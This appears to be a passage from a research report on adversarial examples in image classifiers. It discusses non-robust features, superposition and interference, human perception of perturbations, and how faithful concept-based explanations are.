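In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tried to determine whether the fragile patterns belong to visible things. They combined two of Ilyas and colleagues' constructions. They trained a network on a deterministic relabelled set, so that only fragile patterns could help it with real pictures. They then tested it on robustified pictures, in which the only useful patterns should be those that an adversarially trained network uses.

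If the non-robust features were independent of the robust ones, the network should have scored no better than chance, and the shifted labels should have pushed it below chance. On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, it scored between 11.1% and 14.3%, depending on the robustness of the network used to build the test pictures. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is about 11%, it scored between 21.8% and 24.4%. Springer and colleagues conclude that some non-robust features respond to small parts, such as a cat's whiskers, of the things that robust features detect.

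The margin on CIFAR-10 is small, and the conclusion depends on the test pictures containing no separate non-robust features. Crawford and colleagues later found that robustified data sets still contain such features. The network may therefore have recognised some leftover features unrelated to whiskers or noses. The experiment makes it plausible that fragile details of familiar things contribute, but does not show how much.

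If non-robust contributions do play a part, a concept word is still a good approximation on ordinary photographs. Real whiskers nearly always come with the fine pattern that the classifier detects, so "whiskers" gives the right prediction even though it describes the wrong thing. The word fails when an image contains one without the other, as happens under adversarial attack. In his objection to Ilyas and colleagues' definition, Nakkiran says that for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural data. If so, no collection of natural photographs could reveal which of the two a classifier uses.

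A more precise word might not help with other classifiers, either. Springer and colleagues tested an ordinary network on pictures rebuilt from the features of another ordinary network, and it scored 58.3%. When they rebuilt the pictures from a slightly robust network's features instead, the score rose to 79.9%. They infer that networks tend to share robust features but differ in their non-robust ones. One network might respond to the texture of the dog's nose and another to some other detail of the dog, so each would need its own vocabulary.

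### How overlapping directions interfere

Suppose a network represents each feature as a vector of length 1 in its latent space. If the vectors are at right angles to one another, the network can read off the strength of each feature without interference from the others. But a 20-dimensional space has room for only 20 vectors at right angles, so if the network stores more than 20 features, some of their vectors must overlap.

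Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading for feature j as

reading of j = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i), summed over all other features i

The sum is the interference, where a_j is the strength of feature j and v_j is its direction. The dot product v_j · v_i measures how much two directions overlap, and is 0 when they are at right angles.

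In an invented example, a network with a feature for dog noses is given a photograph of a cat. The dog-nose feature's own strength is 0, but three other features are active at strength 1. Two overlap with it by 0.1 and one by −0.1, so its reading is 0.1. The network can learn to ignore readings below, say, 0.3. This works on natural photographs because only a few features are active at once and their effects partly cancel out.

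An adversary can choose a combination of features that natural photographs never produce. Suppose the network also has features for sails, bricks and 98 other things, each with an overlap of 0.1 with the dog-nose direction. If a change to the pixels raises each of them by 0.05, the dog-nose reading rises by 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.6, and the network proceeds as if it had detected a dog's nose. The adversary can do the same at every layer, so the false readings build up.

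An explanation that reports the strengths of the features, with dog nose at 0, would describe the picture correctly but would not show why the dog score rose. Reporting the readings instead, with dog nose at 0.6, would match what the network goes on to compute, but "dog nose" would no longer mean what people mean by it.

If the remaining step only multiplies and adds, an explanation can include the interference by listing the effect of every feature on the dog score, with entries such as "sails, +0.005". The list would be complete and every entry would have a name, but a hundred entries would be for things that nobody sees in the photograph. The alternative is to list the overlap between each pair of features, and even 100 features have 4,950 pairs.

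Interference could also explain why adversarial changes look like noise. Gorton and Lewis suggest that these changes look meaningless because they act on many features connected only by their overlap with the target. Mouton and colleagues instead attribute the noise-like look of non-robust features to their brittleness.

### Changing the amount of superposition

To test whether superposition causes vulnerability, Gorton and Lewis used a toy model that Elhage and colleagues devised in 2022. The model takes 100 numbers, each giving the strength of one feature, compresses them to 20, and is trained to reconstruct the original 100. It involves no images or classes, but the researchers know exactly what the features are and how much their directions overlap.

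The model packs in more features when each is active less often, because they then rarely interfere with one another. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, with features active anywhere from 10% to 100% of the time. They attacked each model by adding a change to its inputs that was chosen to worsen the reconstruction and was 10% as long as the average input. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where the models arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions.

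They also intervened in the other direction by training new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, which made the models more robust. These models had less superposition than ordinary ones trained on equally sparse features. In one pair they compared in detail, average interference between different features was about twice as high in the ordinary model.

The number of features a network represents could also explain these results, because more features give an adversary more to manipulate, whether or not their directions overlap. Making features rarer changes both this number and the overlap. It also changes the test data, although Gorton and Lewis expect that change to weaken the observed trend.

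*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) shows, with the same kind of toy model, that adversarial training does not separate the two causes either. Adversarially trained models represented fewer features. Elimadi then built data with 30 features designated as robust and 70 as non-robust. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels tested, while the ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels.

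If image classifiers behave in the same way, adversarial training reduces superposition because it removes non-robust features, leaving fewer features to represent and so less overlap between them. The interference account would then depend on the non-robust features it was supposed to replace.

But the exact match depends largely on how Elimadi set up the data. The robust features were 30 times as strong as the non-robust ones, so they counted 900 times as much in the squared error the model minimised. By a rough calculation, the attack permitted at the highest sparsity was more than four times as large as the strongest non-robust feature. The model also had no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here meant only "weak". The experiment shows that adversarial training discards weak signals that an attack can overwhelm, but not that those signals resemble the predictive patterns in photographs.

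Stevinson and colleagues come closer to separating overlap from the number of features. In their artificial task, each input contains separate evidence for several classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most total evidence, so it can be recalculated after any change to the input. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it placed the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct one. In another test, they forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest. Attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

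They also calculated the best attack from the overlaps, and the changes that a standard attack found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with it (1 would mean the same direction). The best attack's effect on other classes depends on how the class directions are arranged, even when the number of classes and dimensions stays the same. Suppose a network fits three classes into two dimensions, with the cat direction at (1, 0) and the dog direction at (0, 1). Turning a cat into a dog means moving along (−1, 1), the difference between them. If the truck direction is (1, 1)/√2, its product with (−1, 1) is 0, and the best attack leaves the truck evidence unchanged. If the truck direction is (1, −1)/√2, the product is −√2, about −1.41, and the best attack lowers the truck evidence more than the cat evidence, for which the product is −1.

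Overlap between features is therefore enough to make a simple network vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Stevinson and colleagues say that overlap is not necessary, and that attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input.

### What happens in image classifiers

Nobody can list the true features of an image classifier, so researchers have to estimate superposition indirectly. The measure used in the toy models sums the squared weights. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the result arbitrarily. The toy models use the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so the scale of the weights is meaningful there, but ordinary classifiers have no such constraint.

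Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a latent representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They expected the approximation error to be larger where more features overlap. They fitted autoencoders to four stages of each of a set of ResNet18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. With the same number of directions allowed per picture, the autoencoders reconstructed the representations of the more robust networks more accurately.

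They also counted the active directions in the last stage. Clean pictures activated 126 on average, and pictures changed by a strong multi-step attack activated 351. A simpler one-step attack raised the count only to 128. The large increase fits the idea that strong attacks change many features at once, but an autoencoder might also activate more directions for any representation unlike those it normally receives.

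The test cannot show that superposition causes vulnerability in ResNet18, because Gorton and Lewis could only change the model's robustness and observe the autoencoder's error. They had no way to change superposition and observe the effect on robustness. They could think of no cause for the lower error other than reduced superposition, but even if they are right, adversarial training may have reduced superposition by removing non-robust features, as in Elimadi's model. Gorton and Lewis accept that adversarial examples may have other causes and that they cannot say how much superposition contributes.

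Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but to estimate how many neurons a layer would need to represent its features without interference. In small networks trained to distinguish only two classes, adversarial training raised this number up to twofold. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deep ones. The rise in the deep layers disappeared when they made the network a quarter as wide.

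Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while one with too little capacity drops some. This can be reconciled with Gorton and Lewis's result, because the thousand classes of ImageNet require more of a ResNet18's capacity than the ten of CIFAR-10. But it contradicts the rule that more robust networks have less superposition. Attacks may still exploit interference, which depends on how the feature directions are arranged as well as how many there are. Bereska and colleagues also warn that their feature counts depend on the autoencoder and are suitable only for comparisons.

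Network shape poses another difficulty for the superposition account. Huang and colleagues reported in 2022 that deep, narrow networks are more robust than shallow, wide ones with similar accuracy and the same number of parameters. The account predicts the opposite if narrow layers have to pack their features more tightly. But a deep network may spread its features over more layers, so that each layer holds fewer. Researchers can't settle this without a reliable count of features.

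Stevinson and colleagues looked for signs of interference in vision transformers by forcing each network to compute its class scores from a short list of numbers. They compared the overlap between class directions with an attack's effect on classes other than the original and the target. When a CIFAR-10 network computed its ten scores from only two numbers, the correlation was 0.89. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for instance, also lowered the horse score and raised the ship score. With ten numbers, the correlation fell to 0.16.

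Part of the high correlation follows from the design, because a network that derives ten scores from two numbers can hardly change one score without changing others. Another result from the study is less favourable to interference as the main cause. As the list grew from two numbers to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. This overlap affected which other scores an attack disturbed, but had little effect on whether it succeeded. Interference in earlier layers could still be responsible, but Stevinson and colleagues did only preliminary tests there.

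### Why other networks share the weakness

A second network can learn from adversarial changes to recognise real dogs, which is hard to explain if the changes only exploit overlaps inside the first network. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the changes contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in their own right. They offer this as a theoretical explanation and did not test it with relabelled pictures.

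Stevinson and colleagues provide part of the missing mechanism by showing that correlations in the data can give different networks the same overlaps between features, and therefore the same weaknesses. In their artificial task, networks trained on uncorrelated data each arranged their features differently, and an attack on one network fooled another only 5% of the time. When features were strongly correlated in the data, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and the rate rose to 98%.

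A change that affects several networks could be acting on a predictive pattern in the data or on overlaps between features that the networks have in common. Crawford and colleagues treat such a change as evidence of a predictive pattern. Their method can identify errors peculiar to one network, but it cannot distinguish separate predictive patterns from shared interference.

The deterministic experiment is harder to explain by interference. Shared overlaps explain why two trained networks make the same mistake, but not why a new network can learn something from the changed pictures that also works on real ones. For interference to explain this, the small increases in many features must form a combination that also occurs, at least faintly, in real dogs. That combination is itself a predictive pattern that people cannot see, even if they can name each of its components.

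Li and colleagues also challenge the idea that non-robust features are separate predictive patterns. In their experiments, these features lost most of their usefulness when encoders learned without labels. They compare these features to a backdoor, a mark that someone adds to training pictures so that a network associates it with a class. The network can use the mark to predict labels even though the mark is unrelated to what the picture shows.

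The comparison with a backdoor is limited because someone has to add a backdoor to the pictures, whereas the deterministic experiment indicates that unaltered photographs already contain the fragile patterns in some form. Li and colleagues do show that the data alone do not determine which fragile patterns a network uses. This result fits the interference account, in which different training could produce different overlaps. It fits equally well with the patterns being separate features that a network is encouraged to learn only when it is trained with labels.

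### Which accounts can be true together

Most of these accounts are compatible. Those based on separate patterns or fragile details concern what pictures contain, while superposition concerns how a network stores what it has learned. A network could store an unnameable pattern, the texture of a dog's nose and an ordinary feature for sails in overlapping directions, and an attack could use all of them at once. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature may be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with.

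Plain errors can exist alongside any of the other possibilities. Nakkiran produced both kinds of adversarial example for the same network, and Crawford and colleagues expect most real cases to lie on a spectrum between them. Interference can also be a plain error if the overlaps are specific to one network and only unnatural combinations of features expose them.

The accounts conflict only if one of them is claimed to explain all adversarial examples. The deterministic experiment shows that not all of them are plain errors, and Nakkiran's examples show that not all of them come from predictive patterns. The claim that they all come from interference between nameable features has not been refuted, but its main support comes from toy models.

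For the argument about explanations, it matters most whether the part that human concepts omit contributes to decisions about ordinary photographs. Plain errors hardly contribute, and interference should usually be small because few features are active at once. If non-robust contributions were only errors and interference, premise 1 would hold only in the sense that something unnamed could change the classifier's answer, and an explanation in human concepts could be nearly complete for most photographs. An explanation that omits a separate pattern is incomplete even when nobody has attacked the picture. A fragile detail of something visible is an intermediate case, because the familiar word predicts the classifier's answer on ordinary pictures but misdescribes what it detects. The deterministic experiment does not show whether the predictive patterns are separate from visible things or details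 of them, so we don't know from it whether people lack a word for these patterns or have one that is too coarse.

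## What counts as a human visual concept

Premise 2 is that no human visual concept stands for a non-robust feature. Testing this requires deciding what a human visual concept is, and the term can mean at least four things: a visual property that people's vision responds to, one they can consciously recognise, one they have a word for, or one they could learn to recognise.

A visual feature can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A change to a picture may be too faint for anyone to notice and still make people slightly more likely to guess one answer than another. Most people can tell two knitting patterns apart without knowing a name for either, and many people know the word "melanoma" but could not pick one out from photographs of moles. A medical student who sees nothing unusual in an X-ray may, after some years of training, see what a radiologist sees in it.

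In the argument about explanations, a human visual concept is a property that people can recognise in images and agree about. This recognition must be conscious, because the reader of an explanation has to be able to look at the picture and check whether a feature, such as whiskers, is there. Lacking a word for the property is a smaller obstacle, since people can coin one for something they already recognise.

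If a human visual concept must be recognisable by eye, premise 2 almost follows from the definition of the features it concerns, because nobody can recognise by eye a feature that an invisible change flips. Ilyas and colleagues make this inference when they call the features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". The "thus" is justified only if the permitted changes are invisible and comprehending a feature means recognising it by eye. Psychologists have tested the first assumption, but the second is a philosophical question.

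### A formal definition and a human one

Under the formal definition of Kůr and colleagues, a non-robust feature becomes a concept once someone rescales it to run from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). There are only finitely many digital pictures of a given size, so a non-robust feature f has a smallest value m and a largest value M. The function

c(x) = (f(x) − m) / (M − m)

is therefore a concept in their sense, with exactly the same correlation with the label as f. They chose a broad definition so that they could describe many explanation methods in the same mathematics and bound their errors, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether anyone can see the concept.

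Methods that discover concepts automatically leave the user to name each one by looking at representative pictures or highlighted regions. A user would probably give the name "whiskers" to a function that responds only to the fine texture of whiskers.

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) consider a concept difficult to define precisely, so *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* lists three requirements instead. A concept should be meaningful, so that different people associate similar meanings with it, and coherent, so that its examples look like one another and unlike examples of other concepts. It should also be important for the classifier's prediction.

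The ACE method cuts photographs of one class into segments at three levels of detail, feeds each segment to the classifier, and groups the segments whose latent representations are close together. It then drops the outliers and ranks the groups by importance. For police vans, the top groups included tyres and the police logo.

About 30 people tried to pick the odd one out of six images. They succeeded 99% of the time with ACE's groups and 97% of the time with hand-labelled concepts. But when they described a group in one word, on average 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one group, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". People can thus recognize a group without agreeing on its name, which is a good reason to treat recognition and naming separately.

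But people can agree perfectly about what a set of segments shows while the classifier responds to something else in them, and these tests wouldn't detect that. A segment of zebra skin, for example, contains the stripes and also every finer pattern in the skin. Ghorbani and colleagues pasted segments from the four most important groups at random onto a blank image, and for 20 of the 100 classes the classifier still gave the right answer more than 80% of the time. It could have been using features such as stripes, or the finer patterns.

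### Brief glimpses of visible changes

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether changes that fool networks also mislead people who only glimpse the picture. They designed each change to fool ten networks at once. Each network received the picture through a filter that blurred it roughly as the eye does, which steered the changes towards patterns that people can pick up. Thirty-eight people saw the pictures for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

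In one condition, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for an aeroplane that the attack had altered towards "dog". They chose the attack's target more often than chance for all three pairs of classes. When one of the answers was right, they made more errors on attacked images than on images with the same change added upside down. The upside-down change is just as large but had almost no effect on networks, so a general loss of picture quality can't easily explain the difference.

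*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher for the altered pictures than for those with the upside-down changes.

The participants were responding to something in the pictures, so this is evidence about seeing. It has little bearing on premise 2, because Elsayed and colleagues deliberately made the changes large enough to notice. They altered colour values by up to 32 of the 255 brightness steps, and by up to 40 when neither answer was right, compared with about 2 steps in the relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10. They also noticed that the changes often broke up edges, strengthened them or altered textures, which people can see and describe. People with unlimited time generally still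 saw the original class.

### Slightly biased choices

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested much smaller changes, of at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps, with no time limit. In each of three online experiments, about 390 people saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a given class.

In the third of these experiments, a participant might see two pictures of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and have to say which looked more like a cat. In other rounds, the question was which looked more like a truck. People answered the two questions differently for the same pair, so they can't simply have been choosing the less distorted picture.

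Across all sizes of change, people agreed with the networks about 53% to 57% of the time, depending on the experiment, where guessing gives 50%. In the omelette experiment with changes of at most 2 steps, people agreed with the networks 52% of the time. A network that was not used to compute the changes agreed with the others 85.3% of the time. A person who sensed the change in 4% of the trials and guessed in the rest would also reach 52%.

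Changes of this size would undermine premise 2 if a response of the visual system were enough to make something a human concept, because people's vision evidently responds to part of what the attack adds. But a rate of 52% is far from recognition. Suppose 1,001 people vote on each pair, each independently right 52% of the time. The majority would detect the pattern correctly about 90% of the time, even though no single voter could reliably point to the picture that contains it.

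People also may not have been responding to the non-robust part of the change. An attack shifts robust features slightly too, as Goh found when he measured leakage in the relabelled training sets, and someone comparing two versions side by side may notice slightly stronger edges in one. Another experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues fits this explanation. People preferred changes from a transformer to changes from a convolutional network, and their preference rose weakly (a correlation of 0.16) with the amount of edge structure in the change.

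The case for premise 2 assumed that people see the same whiskers, ears and fur in a photograph and in its adversarial copy. A forced choice between the two can reveal a tiny difference. But the assumption holds for ordinary judgements about a single picture, because people who classified altered pictures one at a time made few errors even when the changes reached 16 steps.

### Guessing what the machine said

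In Zhou and Firestone (2018), *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, participants instead had to guess which label a machine had assigned to a picture. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", artificial patterns that a network confidently assigns to a familiar class, such as a round golden blob that it classifies as a bagel. Seven of the eight experiments had 200 participants each, and the other had 400. When people chose among 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with the machine more often than chance.

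Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out how little it took to count as agreeing. Someone who matched the machine on two pictures out of 48 was already above chance, and by the same method of counting about 45% of blindfolded participants would agree with the machine. They recalculated the results as the average share of pictures on which people and machine agreed:

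| Pictures and choices | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, with the question "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight images resembling television static | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits, nine labels | 16.0% | 11.1% |
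| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface, seen from three angles | 59.6% | 50% |

People still beat chance throughout, and Dujmović and colleagues ran new experiments to find out how. One fooling image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network classifies it as a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy choice when the alternatives are random, so the researchers replaced them with labels for objects that share the visible property, in this case lighter, missile and table lamp. Over ten such images, people's agreement with the network fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where guessing gives 25%. The researchers also produced new static-like images, and people did not beat chance on any of them.

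The participants mostly made educated guesses from concepts they already had, such as "orange" and "curved". Zhou and Firestone distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, and the golden blob looks like a bagel in the same way. A participant can choose "bagel" for the blob without understanding how the network arrived at that label.

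These pictures don't test premise 2 either, because their patterns were visible. Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the best-known adversarial photograph, a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after a tiny change to every pixel. In many versions of that picture, the change is smaller than one brightness step, so a monitor can't display it. Zhou and Firestone attribute such failures to the limits of the eye, not to the concepts people use to classify objects.

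Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also fail when the colours of a picture or the pose of an object change. They think networks often rely on features that "humans can see but ignore". Both explanations may be correct, for different features. An explanation can point out a feature that people can see but ignore, so premise 2 is false of that feature. The premise is most likely to be true of patterns too faint for people to see.

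None of these experiments trained people to see such patterns, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone could learn to. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and Firestone's television-static experiment, in which accuracy rose over the eight trials. But people may have improved by ruling out images they had already used, because every trial showed the same eight images and each label belonged to a different one.

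### Shapes in averaged perturbations

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, looked at the changes themselves. For each of 200 photographs, they used each of 270 networks to compute ten changes, adding slightly different noise to the photograph each time, and averaged the 2,700 results. Once rescaled to be visible, the average often showed the outline of the animal or object in the photograph.

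Groups of twelve people then tried to name what they saw, choosing from 20 classes. They were right 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Changes computed from a single network looked like noise. Menn and colleagues did not test people on these, but a network they used as a substitute scored 5.5% on them, about the same as guessing, and 56% on the averaged changes.

The shapes were recognisable because the attack had reduced the contrast of the original object, so the change made to a photograph of a frog was a faint negative of the frog. When Menn and colleagues used attacks to push images towards a chosen class, recognisable traits of that class appeared mainly if it was closely related to the original one. For example, a hen pushed towards the class "cock" gained a larger and redder crest.

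This experiment comes closer than the others to showing that people recognise something in the changes. But they recognised the shapes only after averaging and amplification, and the averaging may have removed the features that premise 2 is about. Springer and colleagues' results suggest that networks share robust features but differ in their non-robust ones. If so, averaging over 270 networks keeps the robust part and cancels much of the non-robust part. An explanation of one particular classifier has to account for the noise-like pattern that this classifier responds to.

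Menn and colleagues argue that the recognisable features cause most of the loss in accuracy. When they kept only the part of the attack's change to the image that lay on the object, the accuracy of four test networks fell from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0%. Keeping only the part on the background lowered it to between 60.6% and 69.0%. The comparison shows that changes to the object lower accuracy more, but not which of the object's features are responsible, because the area inside a frog's outline contains the fine patterns of its skin as well as its shape.

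They also suggest that recognisable features partly explain why networks can learn from mislabelled pictures. That is plausible when the targets are random, but it can't explain why the deterministic version works, because traces of those features only lower the score there.

### A pattern that only instruments can detect

Ilyas and colleagues open their blog post with a story about a distant planet called Erm. Its inhabitants, the Nets, live in total blindness except when they look at a secret collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures called See-Far. The pictures mean nothing to them, but a Net's social rank depends on sorting them into ten arbitrary categories, and as Nets grow older they discover more and more tell-tale patterns that help. (The names are puns on neural networks and CIFAR, the data set used in many of the experiments.)

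A Net has never seen a cat in life, so it has no reason to find whiskers more meaningful than a faint speckle that predicts the category equally well. If someone added the speckle typical of one category to a picture from another, people would say the picture looked the same, but a Net would find it obviously different. On Erm the speckle could be a visual concept in all four senses, since Nets respond to it and recognise it, and could name it and teach it to their young.

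Whether a pattern is inscrutable therefore depends on who is looking. This undermines the idea that non-robust features are meaningless in themselves, since human vision may simply be unsuited to interpreting them. It doesn't refute premise 2, which is about human vision.

People can sometimes understand a pattern that they can't see. One invented example, for 32-by-32 pictures, is the average brightness of the odd columns minus that of the even columns. In this example, the value is typically +1 brightness step for cats and −1 for dogs. Anyone who knows what an average is can understand this definition, and a simple program can compute the value exactly. An attacker who lowers every odd column by one step and raises every even column by one step moves a typical cat's value from +1 to −1. The length of this change is about 0.22, less than half of what Ilyas and colleagues allowed in their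 relabelling experiments, and hardly anyone would see it in a photograph.

This feature counts as a concept under some definitions but not others. Under Kůr and colleagues' definition, it is a concept once someone has rescaled it. It also meets Freiesleben's criterion, since people can use it and communicate about it. It fails Ghorbani and colleagues' coherence requirement because pictures with a high value for the feature need not look alike.

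It is most naturally described as a human concept but not a visual one. Blood pressure is similar, because doctors measure it, discuss it and give it as a reason for a diagnosis, although they can't see it.

Premise 2 is true of the column pattern only because the premise is restricted to visual concepts. Ilyas and colleagues drew a broader conclusion in 2019, ruling out faithful explanations that are meaningful to humans in any way. But an explanation that listed whiskers, pointy ears and a column difference of +1.2 would be meaningful to a reader with a computer. The argument from invisibility supports only the narrower conclusion about human visual concepts, and does not rule out explanations that include measured quantities.

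The length of the formula limits this possibility. The column pattern takes one sentence to define. A linear feature of a CIFAR-10 picture, the kind Goh analysed, can require 3,072 weights, and a feature deep inside a network may depend on millions. A computer can evaluate such a formula, but a person who reads it learns little more than they would from a printout of the network.

### Unused concepts and processing artefacts

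Freiesleben describes what concepts do rather than defining them. Someone who has a concept can judge fairly competently what it applies to and can use it to perform certain tasks, and both abilities come in degrees. He lists four kinds of feature that a network might use to tell sweaters from shoes: the shape that defines the class; cues that people also use, such as pleats and shoelaces; textures that are typical of sweaters but that people don't rely on; and incidental features of the data set, such as the background.

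He thinks people probably ignore the sweater texture because other features are more predictive and easier to recognise from a distance. If so, it is a concept people haven't needed, which is a much weaker claim than saying they couldn't have it. He speculates that people leave many more useful concepts unused than they use. The sweater texture is a poor guide to the hardest cases, because people can see a knitted texture if they look closely, but looking closely doesn't help with a pattern that a change of two brightness steps can reverse.

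Freiesleben also faults classifiers for giving features the wrong importance. He argues that a panda's shape should outweigh its texture, even if the classifier associates that texture with gibbons. When this is the only problem, ordinary words are enough to explain that the classifier gave texture too much weight, so premise 2 is not involved.

Buckner asks whether the inscrutable features are real regularities that people miss or artefacts of the way deep networks process pictures. Similarly, a bright ring in a photograph of a lamp may be part of the lamp or a reflection inside the camera. As Freiesleben reads him, Buckner thinks we could learn about natural kinds by studying predictive concepts that people don't yet know. Natural kinds are categories, such as the chemical elements, that supposedly exist independently of human goals.

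The evidence on Buckner's question is mixed. The deterministic experiment supports regularities, but Li and colleagues' results for networks trained without labels suggest that the patterns depend a good deal on one way of training.

The answer would affect what a reader could learn from a new concept. If the pattern belongs to cats, naming it would add to what people can say about cats, as the discovery of ultraviolet markings added to what botanists can say about flowers. If it is an artefact, people could still name it and use the name competently, as photographers do with "lens flare", but an explanation that mentioned it would give a fact about the classifier and not about the animal in the picture.

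## Whether a faithful explanation must mention everything that affects the decision

Premise 3 is that a faithful explanation mentions everything the decision depends on. So far, this report has called an explanation faithful if it matches what the classifier computes. Researchers usually test this by checking whether the classifier's output can be recovered from the explanation alone. An explanation can do well on that test while leaving out most of what produced the output.

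### Recovering the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, work backwards from an explanation to the classifier's output. For this they need a surrogate, a rule that turns the explanation into predicted class scores. If the explanation is a list of concepts with weights, the surrogate can multiply each concept's strength in the picture by its weight and add up the results. Faithfulness is then

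average over images x of d( f(x), s(e(x)) )

Here f(x) is the classifier's output, e(x) is the explanation, s is the surrogate and d is a distance between two outputs. An average distance of 0 means the explanation is perfectly faithful, and larger averages mean it is less faithful. In the invented example of a cat image with a score of 10 and named concepts that add up to 9, the distance is 1.

The result depends on the surrogate, the distance and the images. Kumar and Ahuja want the surrogate to be as simple as possible, because it represents the reasoning a reader would need to get from the explanation to the decision. A large network might recover the right scores from an explanation too poor for a reader to do the same.

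Their test of different distances shows why counting matching decisions isn't enough. They took a perfect explanation of a network's last layer and replaced the concepts' weights with random numbers. The resulting surrogate still chose the same top class as the network for 97.5% of the pictures. But its ranking of the classes had a correlation of only 0.13 with the network's, and its class probabilities were far off.

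The definition covers every possible image, including television static and photographs altered to fool the classifier. Nobody can test them all, so Kumar and Ahuja average over ordinary test images. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) defines faithfulness relative to a distribution of data. An explanation can therefore be faithful for natural photographs but not for slightly altered copies of them.

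### Ears and a faint pattern

A hypothetical classifier that uses two features to tell cats (label +1) from dogs (label −1) shows how large the difference can be. The ear feature r is +1 for pointy ears and −1 for floppy ones, and it matches the label 90% of the time. The other feature is a faint pattern in 400 pixels. Each pixel averages +0.1 in cats and −0.1 in dogs, with random noise of standard deviation 1, so a single pixel barely helps to tell cats from dogs. Adding up all 400 and dividing by 20 gives a number n that averages +2 for cats and −2 for dogs. Within each class, n has a variance of 1 and is independent of r.

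The best classifier weights each feature by the logarithm of how much likelier its value is for a cat than for a dog. For the ears this is ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, times r. For the pattern it is 4n. The score is therefore

2.2r + 4n

and the classifier answers "cat" when the score is positive. It is right about 98.8% of the time.

Suppose someone explains this classifier by saying "it goes by the ears". The corresponding surrogate predicts "cat" for pointy ears and "dog" for floppy ones, and it matches about 90% of the classifier's decisions. Yet flipping r would change only about 7% of the decisions. The ears can determine the decision only when n lies between −0.55 and 0.55, and in a typical cat the pattern contributes 8 points and the ears 2.2.

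The agreement is high mainly because the ear explanation and the classifier both usually give the correct label. A classifier that used only the pattern would still agree with the ear explanation on 88% of pictures.

If an adversary shifts each of the 400 pixels by 0.2 (a fifth of the noise) against the label and leaves the ears alone, n moves by 400 × 0.2 / 20 = 4, so cats now average −2 and dogs +2. The ear explanation now matches only about 17% of the classifier's decisions. In a test where half the pictures were ordinary and half were shifted, it would match about 53%.

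An explanation can also give the ears a weight. The correct weight is 2.2, the one the classifier uses. But fitting a weight by least squares to the classifier's scores on ordinary pictures, with the ears as the only input, gives 8.6. Pointy ears usually come with a cat-like pattern, so the fitted weight includes most of the pattern's effect.

| Measure | Ordinary pictures | Shifted pictures |
|---|---|---|
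| Decisions that agree with the ears | 90% | 17% |
| Average distance from the score, ear weight 2.2 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Average distance from the score, ear weight 8.6 | 4.5 | 13.3 |

On ordinary pictures, the weight that overstates the ears' influence almost fourfold looks more faithful than the correct one. The error is visible on the shifted pictures because they separate the ears from the pattern. So when faithfulness is averaged over ordinary pictures alone, an explanation can score higher if it attributes an unnamed concept's effect to a named one.

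### Plausibility, accuracy and mechanism

"It goes by the ears" is also easy to believe, since people use ears to tell cats from dogs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this plausibility and insist on evaluating it separately from faithfulness. They write about language-processing systems, but the distinction applies equally to images. In their worst case, a judge relies on a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

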